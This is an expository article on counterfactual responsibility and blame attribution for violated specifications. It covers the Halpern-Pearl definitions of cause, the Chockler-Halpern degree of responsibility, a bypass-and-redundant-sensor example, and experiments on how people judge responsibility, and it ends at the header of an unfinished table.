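# Assigning responsibility and blame to the inputs behind a violated specification

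## Setting up the violated specification as a function of its inputs

In computer science, responsibility attribution means rating how much each input or component of a system contributed to a failure. The failure is the violation of a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as that every request eventually receives a grant, or that a car reaches the end of a track without a collision. Each rating is a number, usually between 0 and 1, based on counterfactuals. An analyst changes an input, alone or together with others, and checks whether the failure goes away.

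The counterfactual idea of causation goes back at least to David Hume. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave it a mathematical form in *Causes and Explanations*, and Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaced the yes-or-no notion of a cause with one that has degrees. Many later applications have been in formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that hardware or software behaves as intended.

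### Who needs more than a verdict

The standard tool of formal verification is the model checker, which explores a finite model of a system and decides whether a specification holds in it. If it doesn't, the model checker usually returns a *counterexample*, a run of the model that violates the specification. According to Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, an engineer then knows *that* the specification fails but has only a rudimentary understanding of why.

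Traces are hard to understand partly because they are so large. A trace of 50 clock cycles over 200 signals holds 10,000 values, and most of them may have nothing to do with the failure. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes a verification engineer who faces such a trace. The engineer wrote the formula that failed, but a logic designer wrote the design and will have to repair it. The engineer has the more basic task of finding out which condition failed, if the formula combines several, and where on the trace. RuleBase, IBM's verification platform, shows this by marking the signal values that caused the failure with red dots on the timing diagram.

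Investigators of an automated system's failure start with less information. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) covers machines such as self-driving cars. Their neural-network controllers are too opaque, and their surroundings too varied, for anyone to guarantee their behaviour before deployment, so some failures will be unexpected. After a crash, investigators already know that the car violated its specification, and they want to find out which features of the scene the crash depended on.

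Both groups ask about a failure that has already happened. A designer can also ask in advance which component has the most power to bring about a violation in any run. Both kinds of question require a function that gives the outcome for every setting of the inputs.

### The violation function

Suppose a system has *n* inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. An *assignment* is one setting of all the inputs, so there are 2ⁿ assignments. The *violation function* f maps an assignment to 1 if the system violates the specification when run with those inputs, and to 0 otherwise. An assignment with f = 1 is a *failing assignment*. Since f depends on both the system and the specification, changing either one can change f.

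To *flip* an input is to change it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, leaving the others unchanged. An input is *critical* under an assignment if flipping it changes the value of f.

A small example will serve from here on. A plant has a protective shutdown, and the specification requires that the shutdown be available at all times. Two redundant channels, A and B, monitor the same pressure, and each reports 1 (limit exceeded) or 0 (normal). When the channels disagree, the control logic locks up and the shutdown is unavailable. Maintenance staff can also disable the shutdown with a bypass switch. Write x = 1 for "bypass on", y for the reading of channel A and z for that of channel B. Then

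f(x, y, z) = x OR (y XOR z),

where XOR, the exclusive or, is 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The function, without the plant, comes from Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions*.

| x (bypass) | y (channel A) | z (channel B) | f | Critical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x, y, z |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | y, z |
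| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | y, z |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x, y, z |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x |

Six of the eight assignments violate the specification. In the two that satisfy it, flipping any single input causes a violation. Four of the failing assignments have an obvious cause, which is the bypass when the channels agree and the disagreement when the bypass is off. The other two have no critical input.

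### Why "would it have failed without this?" is not enough

In the failing assignment x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, the bypass is on and the channels disagree. The but-for test, a natural way to look for the cause, gives an absurd answer here. Under this test, an input is a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, call it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. If the bypass is turned off, the channels still disagree, so the shutdown is still unavailable. If either channel is flipped, the channels agree, but the shutdown is still unavailable because the bypass is on. No input passes the test, so it seems that nothing caused the failure.

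The difficulty arises whenever two causes are each sufficient. Halpern and Hitchcock's example is a forest fire where lightning has struck and an arsonist has dropped a match. An election won 11–0 has the same structure, because no single voter could have changed the result. The difficulty also arises outside invented cases. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simulated car that crashes on a track with several obstacles. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not change the crash, but removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents it.

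Whether changing several inputs together repairs the plant's failure depends on which inputs change, and changing more of them is not always better. Flipping x and y together gives 0, 0, 0, which satisfies the specification, and flipping x and z also satisfies it. Flipping y and z only swaps the two readings, so the failure remains. Flipping all three turns the bypass off but also swaps the readings, so the channels still disagree and the specification is still violated.

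The remedy is to let the analyst change some other inputs first. If the analyst turns the bypass off, the violation persists because the channels disagree, but channel A becomes critical. The set {x} is therefore a *critical set* for y, meaning a set of other inputs that can be changed without altering the outcome, after which y is critical. Likewise, {y} is a critical set for x, since the bypass becomes critical once the channels agree. An input's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the size of its smallest critical set, so an input that needs fewer changes to become critical has a higher degree.

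### Choices that come before the computation

All of this assumes that f has already been written down, and writing it down takes judgement. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that once a modeller has selected the variables, the world determines how they affect one another, but the selection itself is partly subjective. They give the example of a serious traffic accident. An engineer blames the design of the road, an educator poor driver training, a sociologist the pub by the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and each belongs to a model with different variables.

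A factor missing from the model can never receive a score. Halpern (2014) observes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a model of lung cancer without a variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause. The plant's function has no input for the technician who left the bypass on or for the procedure that allowed it, so neither can receive a score. The opposite mistake is to include inputs that are logically tied to each other. "The channels disagree" would be a bad fourth input beside y and z, because it cannot flip while both readings stay the same.

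The analyst must also decide which inputs may change. Elimelech and colleagues vary the obstacles on a track but hold the track constant. Obstacles have positions only relative to a track, and a failure on a different track would arguably be a different failure. In their experiments, Yaacov and colleagues also keep the obstacle that the car hit in place, since removing it would trivially eliminate that crash. These decisions can determine the result. For example, if the law requires the bypass to stay on and the analyst therefore fixes x at 1, then f is 1 whatever the channels do. Both channels then score 0 in a run where each would otherwise have had a positive score.

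An input's degree of responsibility also depends on which values the inputs are allowed to take. Halpern describes an election in which one voter controls a block of 8 votes, another controls a block of 3, and both back the winner. If the rules forbid splitting a block, the smaller voter has degree of responsibility 0, because the larger one decides the result alone. If the rules permit splitting, the smaller voter's degree rises to 1/2, even though the actual votes are the same, because the larger voter could have split the block 4–4 and made the other 3 votes decisive. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) treats a related problem in driving simulations. If each obstacle can only be present or absent, a ranking by responsibility cannot separate some of them, so the paper uses continuous inputs and a score weighted by distance.

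Finally, f = 1 can stand for any violation or for one particular violation. Elimelech and colleagues show a run in which the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but in a different way, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash. In the plant, if the investigators want to explain the lock-up of the control logic rather than the loss of the shutdown in general, the function becomes y XOR z, which does not include the bypass. Both channels are then critical in the run x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, where no input was critical before.

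### How adding or merging variables changes the scores

Suppose next that the bypass consists of two switches, either of which disables the shutdown, and that both were on in the failing run with y = 1 and z = 0. If the bypass is modeled as a single input, one other input must change before channel A becomes critical, so channel A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If each switch has its own input, two others must change, and the degree falls to 1/3 even though the plant is the same. A single input is the better description if one handle moves both switches, but there should be two if two people operate them independently.

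Even the order of the inputs can change. Harder and colleagues give an example with four inputs, here renamed a to d:

g = (b AND NOT a AND NOT c) OR (a AND NOT b) OR d.

Averaged over all assignments, the degree of responsibility is 0.6302 for a and 0.7188 for d. Adding a fifth input e that produces a violation by itself changes the function to g OR e. The averages are then 0.4802 for a and 0.4688 for d, so a now ranks above d. Part of the reason is that when d is 0 and the specification is already violated, switching d on cannot undo the violation, so d scores 0. Such assignments make up 19% of the total without e and 34% with it. Input a always has some critical set, so it never scores 0. Adding a component to a model can therefore reverse the ranking of two existing components, even if the new one interacts with neither.

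A missing variable can also hide the order of events. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. In a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each throw has degree of responsibility 1/2. Chockler and Halpern then add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's degree drops to 0, and Suzy's rises to 1, or stays at 1/2 if the modeller rules out the far-fetched possibility that Billy throws and misses. The plant's function, like the first model, has no variable for order, so it gives the same scores whether the bypass or the disagreement came first. If the order matters to the investigation, the model needs a variable for it.

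*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs a worst case, a sequence of ever larger models in which the same event alternates forever between being a cause and not being one. Halpern and Hitchcock propose a practical check. If adding variables stops changing the verdict after some point, that is a strong reason to accept the model reached there. If the verdict keeps alternating, a lawyer would be right to attack it. The check is good, but it only tests whether something is a cause at all, so a stable verdict does not guarantee a stable score. In the two-switch case, channel A is a cause in both models, but its score changes. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, since it moves the dispute to which model represents the world better. That seems right as long as whoever reports a score also reports the inputs, their possible values and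 the outcome behind it.

### Causal dependence and moral guilt

"Responsibility" and "blame" are loaded words for these quantities. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral judgement seems to need both. Their example is President Truman, who was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether his act was reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed. They concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

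A child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, but his degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations he considered possible beforehand, may well be 0. That average takes some account of what a person knew, but Chockler and Halpern add that capturing intention properly would require a model of motives and preferences. Legal responsibility differs from their measure too. They cite a standard principle of American tort law under which a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under that principle, the bypass's degree of responsibility of 1/2 would not halve the liability of the technician who left it on.

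## Scoring the inputs of one failing run

The degree of responsibility builds on a formal definition of cause that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. The three versions give the same results for most failures but different results for one run of the plant, so anyone who computes these scores should know which version they are based on.

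### Structural equations

A structural-equation model describes a situation with variables and equations. The equations determine the value of each *endogenous* variable from the values of other variables. *Exogenous* variables stand for background factors that the model doesn't explain, and one setting of them is a *context*. In the plant, the context includes whatever led the staff to use the bypass and whatever the two sensors detected, so it determines x, y and z. The remaining equation is f = x OR (y XOR z).

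Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse. So if an engineer restored the shutdown by some other means, that would not turn the bypass off. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and leave all other equations unchanged. Replacing the equation for x with x = 0 therefore shows what would have happened with the bypass off, regardless of why the staff turned it on. If no variable depends on itself through a loop of equations, each combination of context and intervention leads to exactly one outcome.

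Halpern argues that defining causes with a model that already contains causal relationships is not circular, because the equations only express the effects of interventions. They hold for every run of the plant, and by themselves they don't determine which events caused the failure in a particular run.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition, condition by condition

The definition of a cause applies to a model, a context in which the failure occurred, and a candidate cause, such as "the bypass was on". Chockler and Halpern use the original 2001 version, which has three conditions.

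- AC1: The candidate event and the failure both happened.
- AC2: The analyst can divide the endogenous variables into two groups. The first holds the candidate and the variables through which it acts on the outcome. The second is the *contingency*, whose variables the analyst may set to other values. Some division and some setting must satisfy both of these requirements:
  - (a) Under the contingency, changing the candidate removes the failure.
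  - (b) Under the contingency, with the candidate at its actual value, the failure still occurs. This must stay true if the analyst also restores any of the variables in the first group to their actual values.
- AC3: The candidate is minimal, so no part of it satisfies the conditions alone. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

AC2(a) is the but-for test, except that the analyst may change other things first. Without AC2(b), this would allow too many causes, as the rock-throwing example shows. In the simple model, the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. Suzy's throw is a cause under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw, and Billy's throw is a cause by the same argument.

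The richer model has three equations. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, the analyst tries the contingency in which Suzy doesn't throw. AC2(a) holds, because the bottle then shatters only if Billy throws. But AC2(b) fails. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if the analyst restores that fact while Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. No other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause, while Suzy's throw still qualifies under the contingency in which Billy doesn't throw.

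### From cause to degree

Chockler and Halpern use this test to give each cause a score of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of contingency variables that must differ from their actual values. An event that isn't a cause scores 0.

Suppose Mr. B wins an election against Mr. G by 11 votes to 0. One supporter's vote decides the result only if five others switch, making the count 6–5. So k = 5, and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual count is 6–5, each of Mr. B's six supporters is already critical and scores 1, while the five who voted for Mr. G score 0. In a 1001–0 victory, each supporter scores 1/501.

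The count k includes only variables that change, so holding a variable at its actual value does not increase it. Suzy scores 1 in the richer model because the analyst can hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0, and then the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws. No variable in the contingency has changed, so k = 0. But in this contingency Billy throws and misses, even though he is accurate. A modeller who rules it out must stop Billy from throwing, which is one change, and Suzy's score falls to 1/2. Chockler later redefined k as the size of the whole contingency, including variables held at their actual values. Under that count Suzy scores 1/2 in either case.

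### A procedure for Boolean functions

The plant's inputs don't depend on one another, and its function has no intermediate variables. For such functions, Harder and colleagues express the score using only flips and critical sets. The following procedure scores an input i under a failing assignment.

1. Flip input i alone. If the violation disappears, the score is 1.
2. Otherwise, go through the sets of one other input, then the sets of two, and so on.
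3. For each set, flip its members and check that the violation persists. Then flip i as well and check that the violation disappears.
4. At the first set that passes both checks, stop. If it has k members, the score is 1/(k+1).
5. If no set passes, the score is 0.

In the run (1,1,0), where x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, each input's smallest critical set has one member, so every input scores 1/2.

The run (1,0,0) has the bypass on while both channels report a normal pressure. Turning the bypass off restores the shutdown, so x scores 1. For channel A the procedure has to try every set of other inputs:

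| Flipped first | f after that | f after flipping y too | Critical set for y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | no |
| x | 0 | 1 | no, the violation has already gone |
| z | 1 | 1 | no |
| x and z | 1 | 0 | yes |

The smallest critical set has two members, so y scores 1/3, and z scores the same by symmetry. This result is odd because the channels agreed. Channel A gets credit for a lock-up that would have happened only if the bypass had been off and channel B had given a different reading.

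Removing the oddity requires changing the definition of cause, not the formula. Harder and colleagues allow other decreasing functions of k in place of 1/(k+1). With 1/2ᵏ, the channels score 1/4. The channels score 0 under a function that is 1 for k = 0 and 0 otherwise, but that function is the but-for test, which also gives every input 0 in the run (1,1,0).

### Where the three definitions disagree

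*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl that shows the same flaw. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or if C fires a gun that C loaded himself. In the actual case, A loads B's gun but B never fires, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it would have been decisive if B had shot and C had not. Those two changes give A a score of 1/3, the same as the channels.

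The *updated* definition of 2005 closes this gap by requiring in AC2(b) that the failure persist under every part of the contingency as well as under the whole of it. In the prisoner's case, if the analyst makes only one of the two changes and stops C from shooting, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. In the plant, the only contingency that makes channel A critical has the bypass off and channel B reading 1. If the analyst turns the bypass off and changes nothing else, both channels read 0 and the shutdown is available. So y = 0 is not a cause, and neither is z = 0.

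*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that Chockler and Halpern's score assumed that a cause is always a single event. That holds for the original definition, but under the updated one, several events can form a cause together. The pair "y = 0 and z = 0" is not such a cause, because no readings restore the shutdown while the bypass is on, and the actual readings produce no failure once it is off. A combination that includes x = 1 fails AC3, since x = 1 is a cause by itself. The channels are therefore not part of any cause and score 0.

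The *modified* definition of 2015 is simpler. It lets the analyst hold other variables only at their actual values, which makes AC2(b) unnecessary. With the bypass at its actual value of 1, no change to the channels restores the shutdown, so the channels are again not causes.

| Run | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | x, y and z are each a cause | x, y and z are each a cause | x with y is a cause, and so is x with z |
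| (1,0,0) | x, y and z are each a cause | only x | only x |

In the run (1,1,0), the modified definition treats each input as part of a cause. Halpern has adapted the score to the later definitions. According to *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the score should depend on the sizes of both the cause and its contingency. If k + 1 is the total number of members in the two, each input in this run still scores 1/2, because it belongs to a two-member cause with no contingency.

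The difference determines whether a practitioner inspects two working sensors. The flip procedure follows the original definition, whereas Chockler's survey of verification work states the updated condition, so two tools can give different values for channel A's "degree of responsibility". The procedure needs only one extra step to match the updated definition here. Before accepting a critical set, it must flip each smaller selection of the set's members and check that the violation persists. A set of k inputs has 2ᵏ − 2 such selections, so the step takes little computation for small sets. The 1/3 still provides some information, since the channels can disable the shutdown in other runs, but an average over many runs measures that more directly.

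Alternatively, the model can include a variable for the lock-up, which is 1 when the channels disagree. Then the channels are not causes under the original definition either. Under the contingency with the bypass off and channel B at 1, AC2(b) lets the analyst restore the lock-up variable to its actual value of 0, and the failure no longer occurs. Adding the hits to the rock-throwing model is the same repair. The analyst must be able to override the model's internal signals, because flipping the inputs cannot have the same effect.

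The updated definition still allows some doubtful causes. Halpern borrows an example from Livengood in which A wins an election against B by 17 votes to 2. With only two candidates, B's voters are not causes of A's victory. If there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, they become causes under both the original and the updated definition. This is because if eight of A's voters had chosen the third candidate, a B voter who did the same would have produced a tie. The formula then gives that B voter a score of 1/9, slightly less than the 1/8 it gives someone who voted for A. Under the modified definition, B's voters are not part of any cause.

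The modified definition also seems too strict in some cases. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 50 would have been enough to kill the fish. Each company is a cause under the original and updated definitions, but under the modified one only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish, only A is a cause under the modified definition. Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributing cause too.

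A definition based only on the function f cannot settle every case. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a drink that an assassin has decided not to poison. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. This is the same function as for a forest fire that either lightning or a match could start. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, but few would object to calling the lightning a cause of the fire. Halpern and Hitchcock handle such cases by adding a ranking of how normal each situation is, which f does not include. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, only ways to show that it is useful.

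He proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is also a cause under the two older ones. The updated definition is enough for the plant, and it counts each input of the run (1,1,0) as a cause with its own score.

### Why the scores don't add up to 1

The scores add up to 3/2 in the run (1,1,0), 6 in the 6–5 election, and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. The total varies because each score measures how far one input is from being critical, not its share of a fixed amount.

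*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case in which three police marksmen shot a man who was aiming a gun at them during a siege in London. The post-mortem found that each of the three wounds could have killed him by itself. Two other marksmen would have had to hold their fire before any one shot became decisive, so each shot scores 1/3. The man's own act of aiming scores 1, because in their model the marksmen would not otherwise have fired. The scores add up to 2, which Lagnado and colleagues note fits legal practice, where a sentence for murder doesn't shrink merely because there were several perpetrators.

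Dividing every score by the total loses information. Lightning and a match each score 1 if a fire needs both, and 1/2 if either alone is enough. After division, each scores 1/2 in both cases, so an investigator can no longer tell whether preventing one of the two would have prevented the fire.

The undivided scores also measure redundancy. If t is the smallest number of inputs whose joint change alters the outcome, the highest score in the run is 1/t. In any set of t such inputs, changing only t − 1 of them leaves the outcome the same, so those t − 1 form a critical set for the remaining input, which scores at least 1/t. A higher score would require a smaller critical set, and therefore fewer than t changes that alter the outcome, which contradicts the definition of t. The argument also holds for the updated definition, because no selection of fewer than t changes alters the outcome.

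If the highest score in a failing run is 1/3, three inputs have to change before the violation disappears, and an engineer who repairs only one or two will see the system fail again. In a run that satisfies its specification, the same highest score is desirable, because it indicates redundancy. Chockler's example is a request followed by three grants, where the specification demands at least one. Each grant scores 1/3 for the success, and the system still meets its specification if any two are lost. Chockler and Halpern therefore advise designers of fault-tolerant systems to make sure that no component has a high degree of responsibility. A low score for a single input proves little, though, because another input in the same run may score higher. Under the original definition, channel A scores 1/3 in a run where the bypass scores 1.

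Low scores for all the inputs can also indicate a mistake. Chockler and Halpern report that when many states have a low degree of responsibility, either the specification is incomplete or the system has redundant states. Perhaps all three grants were necessary and the specification should have required them.

### Whether people assign responsibility this way

Chockler and Halpern supported their formula with intuitions about examples. Psychologists have since tested it by asking people to judge the members of a team. *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) reported the first test. The 69 participants each played with three computer players and had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. After each of ten rounds, they rated every player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. In one group, a team lost a round if its players' errors added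 up to more than 6. In another, it lost if the worst player was off by more than 2, and in a third, if nobody had the exact answer.

Suppose the players are off by 4, 1, 2 and 3 under the worst-player rule. The players off by 4 and 3 are both over the limit, so neither could have saved the round alone. The but-for test therefore gives everyone 0, while the formula gives those two players 5 out of 10 each. Across all rounds, the median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61 for the formula, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for a rule that rated players only by their own error. The formula fitted 52 participants best, and the own-error rule fitted the other 17 best. However, participants gave more blame for larger errors even when only the limit mattered, and the formula ignores this effect of error size.

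All players in that game had the same role, so people might have divided a fixed amount of blame equally among those who failed. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) ruled this out with a team that wins only if C succeeds, D succeeds, and at least one of A and B succeeds. If all four fail, two others must change before A becomes critical, so A scores 1/3. If B alone succeeds, A's score falls to 1/4, because B's success makes A's unnecessary. If C alone succeeds, A's score rises to 1/2. Three people fail in each of the last two cases, so dividing a fixed amount of blame equally would give A the same share in both. The 83 students in the first experiment rated A's blame at 4.46 out of 7 when B succeeded and 5.43 when C did.

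That difference supports the formula, but two other results don't. Participants blamed A no more when C succeeded than when everyone failed (5.43 against 5.55). And when everyone failed, they blamed C and D more than A and B, although all four score 1/3. Zultan and colleagues explain this by the number of ways a player can become critical. A can become critical in one way, if C and D succeed, while C can in two, if D succeeds together with either A or B.

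Their extended formula counts each of these ways. If the ways need n₁, n₂, … changes, the formula replaces k with 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …), which raises C and D to 1/2 and leaves A and B at 1/3. A later experiment with 40 people tested it on a team that wins if D succeeds and either C succeeds or A and B both do. When all four fail, the original formula gives C and D 1/2 each, and the extended one raises D to 0.6. Participants rated D at 19.25 out of 20 and C at 15.35.

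Lagnado and colleagues found a larger gap in another experiment with 40 people, which compared teams in which every player had to succeed with teams in which one success was enough. When all four players fail in a team that needs every one of them, three others must change before a given player becomes critical, so each player scores 1/4. When all four fail in a team that needs only one success, each player scores 1. Participants nevertheless blamed the player more in the team that needed everyone. They seem to have judged partly by how important a player was before anyone had acted. The formula alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and adding this prior importance raised it to 0.90. With prior importance held constant, a player's average rating still rose from 48 to 82 as the number of changes needed to make that player critical fell from two to none.

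*Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, 2015) used 170 committee votes and found that people held a voter more responsible when the vote was closer to being decisive and when it was unexpected, for instance because the voter went against their own party. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines a person's causal role with what the action reveals about their character. An input such as a bypass switch has no character, so this part of human judgement doesn't carry over to components.

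The most recent experiments found a smaller effect than the formula predicts. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, in *Responsibility for influencing others*, asked three groups of 50 people to rate the contributors to a result that needed at least three out of five. For majorities of three, four and five, the formula gives each contributor 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 would fall from 10 to 3.3. In the first experiment, on club votes, ratings fell by only 0.07 for each additional vote. In the second, where the contributors were gears in a toy, they fell by 0.37 per gear. If one component scores 1 and another 1/3, an engineer should therefore read the scores as counts of necessary changes, since most people would not judge the second component to be a third as responsible.

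Whether a gear could drive others made more difference. Participants gave an average of 8.43 to a gear that could and 6.73 to one that turned independently. Structural equations can represent this if the model includes the link between the gears. If one gear always drives two others and all five are turning, stopping that gear stops three and breaks the toy, so its score is 1 instead of the 1/3 it would get if the model treated the five gears as separate inputs.

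## Averaging over many situations

A degree of responsibility is defined for a single run whose facts are all known. The technician who turns on the plant's bypass can't be sure whether the channels will disagree, and a designer who compares components before the plant is built has no run to score. Both can instead calculate the degree of responsibility in every situation that might arise and average the results, weighting each by the probability of its situation. This average is called *blame*. For the technician, the probabilities describe what he believed. Designers usually treat all assignments as equally likely.

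### Blame relative to what a person considered possible

A *situation* consists of a causal model and a context, so it fixes both how the world works and what the facts are. Chockler and Halpern represent a person's knowledge before an act as a set of situations that the person considers possible, with a probability for each. The degree of blame for an outcome φ is then

blame = Σ Pr(s) · (degree of responsibility of the act for φ in situation s, given that the person acts),

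where the sum runs over all the situations s in the set.

Suppose Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws her rock: the bottle is already broken, both rocks will hit it at once, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8.

Their best-known example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and no marksman knows which is which. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each marksman considered ten situations possible, each with probability 1/10. His shot causes the death in only one of them, so his degree of blame is 1/10.

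Mistaken beliefs can make a marksman's degree of blame the opposite of his degree of responsibility. His degree of blame is 0 if he fires the fatal shot while certain that he has blanks, and 1 if he fires a blank while certain that he has the live bullets.

Blame also differs from the probability of having been a cause. Halpern imagines someone who considers three accounts of a forest fire equally likely. In the first, lightning struck and nobody dropped a match. In the second, lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either alone was enough to start the fire. In the third, both happened again, but the fire needed both. The match is a cause in two of the three accounts, so its probability of being a cause is 2/3. Its degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2 and 1, which average to a degree of blame of 1/2.

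### Which knowledge counts

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies of the side effects. The doctor's degree of responsibility is 1. The degree of blame depends on whose knowledge the probabilities are based on, and at what time.

If the doctor had never heard of the side effects, the drug does not kill the patient in any situation she considered possible, so her degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might reply that the side effects are well documented and that she should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Her degree of blame is high relative to what she should have known. After the death, she will probably think it more likely that the drug was the cause, so her degree of blame is also higher relative to her later beliefs. Chockler and Halpern cite the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, who report that different legal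 theories have used each of these three states of knowledge.

An example from the statistician Glenn Shafer shows how much the degree of blame can depend on when it is assessed. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises a neighbour's probability of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300. Out of 100 such neighbours, 20 would catch a cold anyway, 10 would catch one only because of the spray, and 70 would stay healthy. Before anyone falls ill, Joe's degree of blame is 1/10, and the expected cost of his spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, he can't be one of the 70. The chance that the spray caused it is now 10 out of 30, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damages are $100.

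Halpern recommends the earlier probabilities for someone deciding whether to act and the later ones for someone assessing what has happened. Under the later probabilities, a marksman who learns which rifle had the live bullets has a degree of blame equal to his degree of responsibility. The later probabilities are less suitable for judging a decision because they include information the person could not have used. For example, the doctor's blame rises after the death even though her decision stays the same.

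Suppose the technician at the plant thinks there is a 1% chance that the channels will disagree while the bypass is on. His degree of responsibility is 1 if they agree and 1/2 if they don't, so his degree of blame is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.995. His uncertainty about the channels barely lowers his degree of blame, because the bypass disables the shutdown by itself. But if he mistook the bypass for a light switch, his degree of blame would be 0, unless blame is judged by what he should have known.

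### Why blame does not divide the damages

American tort law often doesn't divide damages according to degrees of responsibility or blame. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the same degree of blame if everyone knew the situation. Chockler and Halpern ask whether each should therefore pay $50. Under *joint and several liability*, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

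Joint and several liability determines who bears the loss when one wrongdoer can't pay, and no measure of causal contribution can determine that.

Legal judgments also differ from the score on who counts as responsible at all. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, but Chockler and Halpern expect that a court would probably hold him partly responsible. In another of their cases, A throws a lit cigarette near a forest, and B deliberately pours oil on the dying flames. Hart and Honoré count only B's act as a cause of the forest fire. In a structural model, A's act is also a cause if B would not have started a fire without seeing A's fire.

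### Blame as a design-time score

A designer can take the same average without considering anyone's beliefs. Harder and colleagues define the blame of an input as its average degree of responsibility over all 2ⁿ equally likely assignments. The average includes assignments that satisfy the specification, where an input gets credit for keeping the outcome as it is, so an input has the same blame for f as for its negation.

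A *share function* turns k into a score. It must equal 1 at k = 0, never increase with k, and approach 0 as k grows. The usual choice is 1/(k+1), but 1/2ᵏ also qualifies, and Halpern thinks it sometimes comes closer to intuition.

The extended formula of Zultan and colleagues counts the different changes that could make an input critical, but no share function does. Halpern suggests a similar count. In the election with blocks of 8 and 3 votes that can be split, only three of the eight possible changes to the larger block make the voter with the smaller block decisive, which would give that voter a score of 3/8 instead of 1/2.

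The strictest share function is the but-for test, which gives 1 at k = 0 and 0 otherwise. Averaging it gives the *influence* of an input, which is the probability that flipping that input changes the outcome when all assignments are equally likely. The proof takes two lines:

1. Under this share function, an input scores 1 in an assignment if flipping it alone changes f, and 0 otherwise.
2. The average of these scores is the fraction of assignments in which flipping the input changes f, which is its influence.

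Harder and colleagues also define a *modified blame*, which is based only on how many other inputs must change before flipping the input in question changes the outcome. Ordinary blame also requires that those other changes alone leave the outcome as it was.

The table gives all three scores for the plant, where f = x OR (y XOR z). Each row covers two of the eight assignments, and channel B always has the same scores as channel A.

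| Situation | Influence: x | Influence: y | Blame: x | Blame: y | Modified blame: x | Modified blame: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
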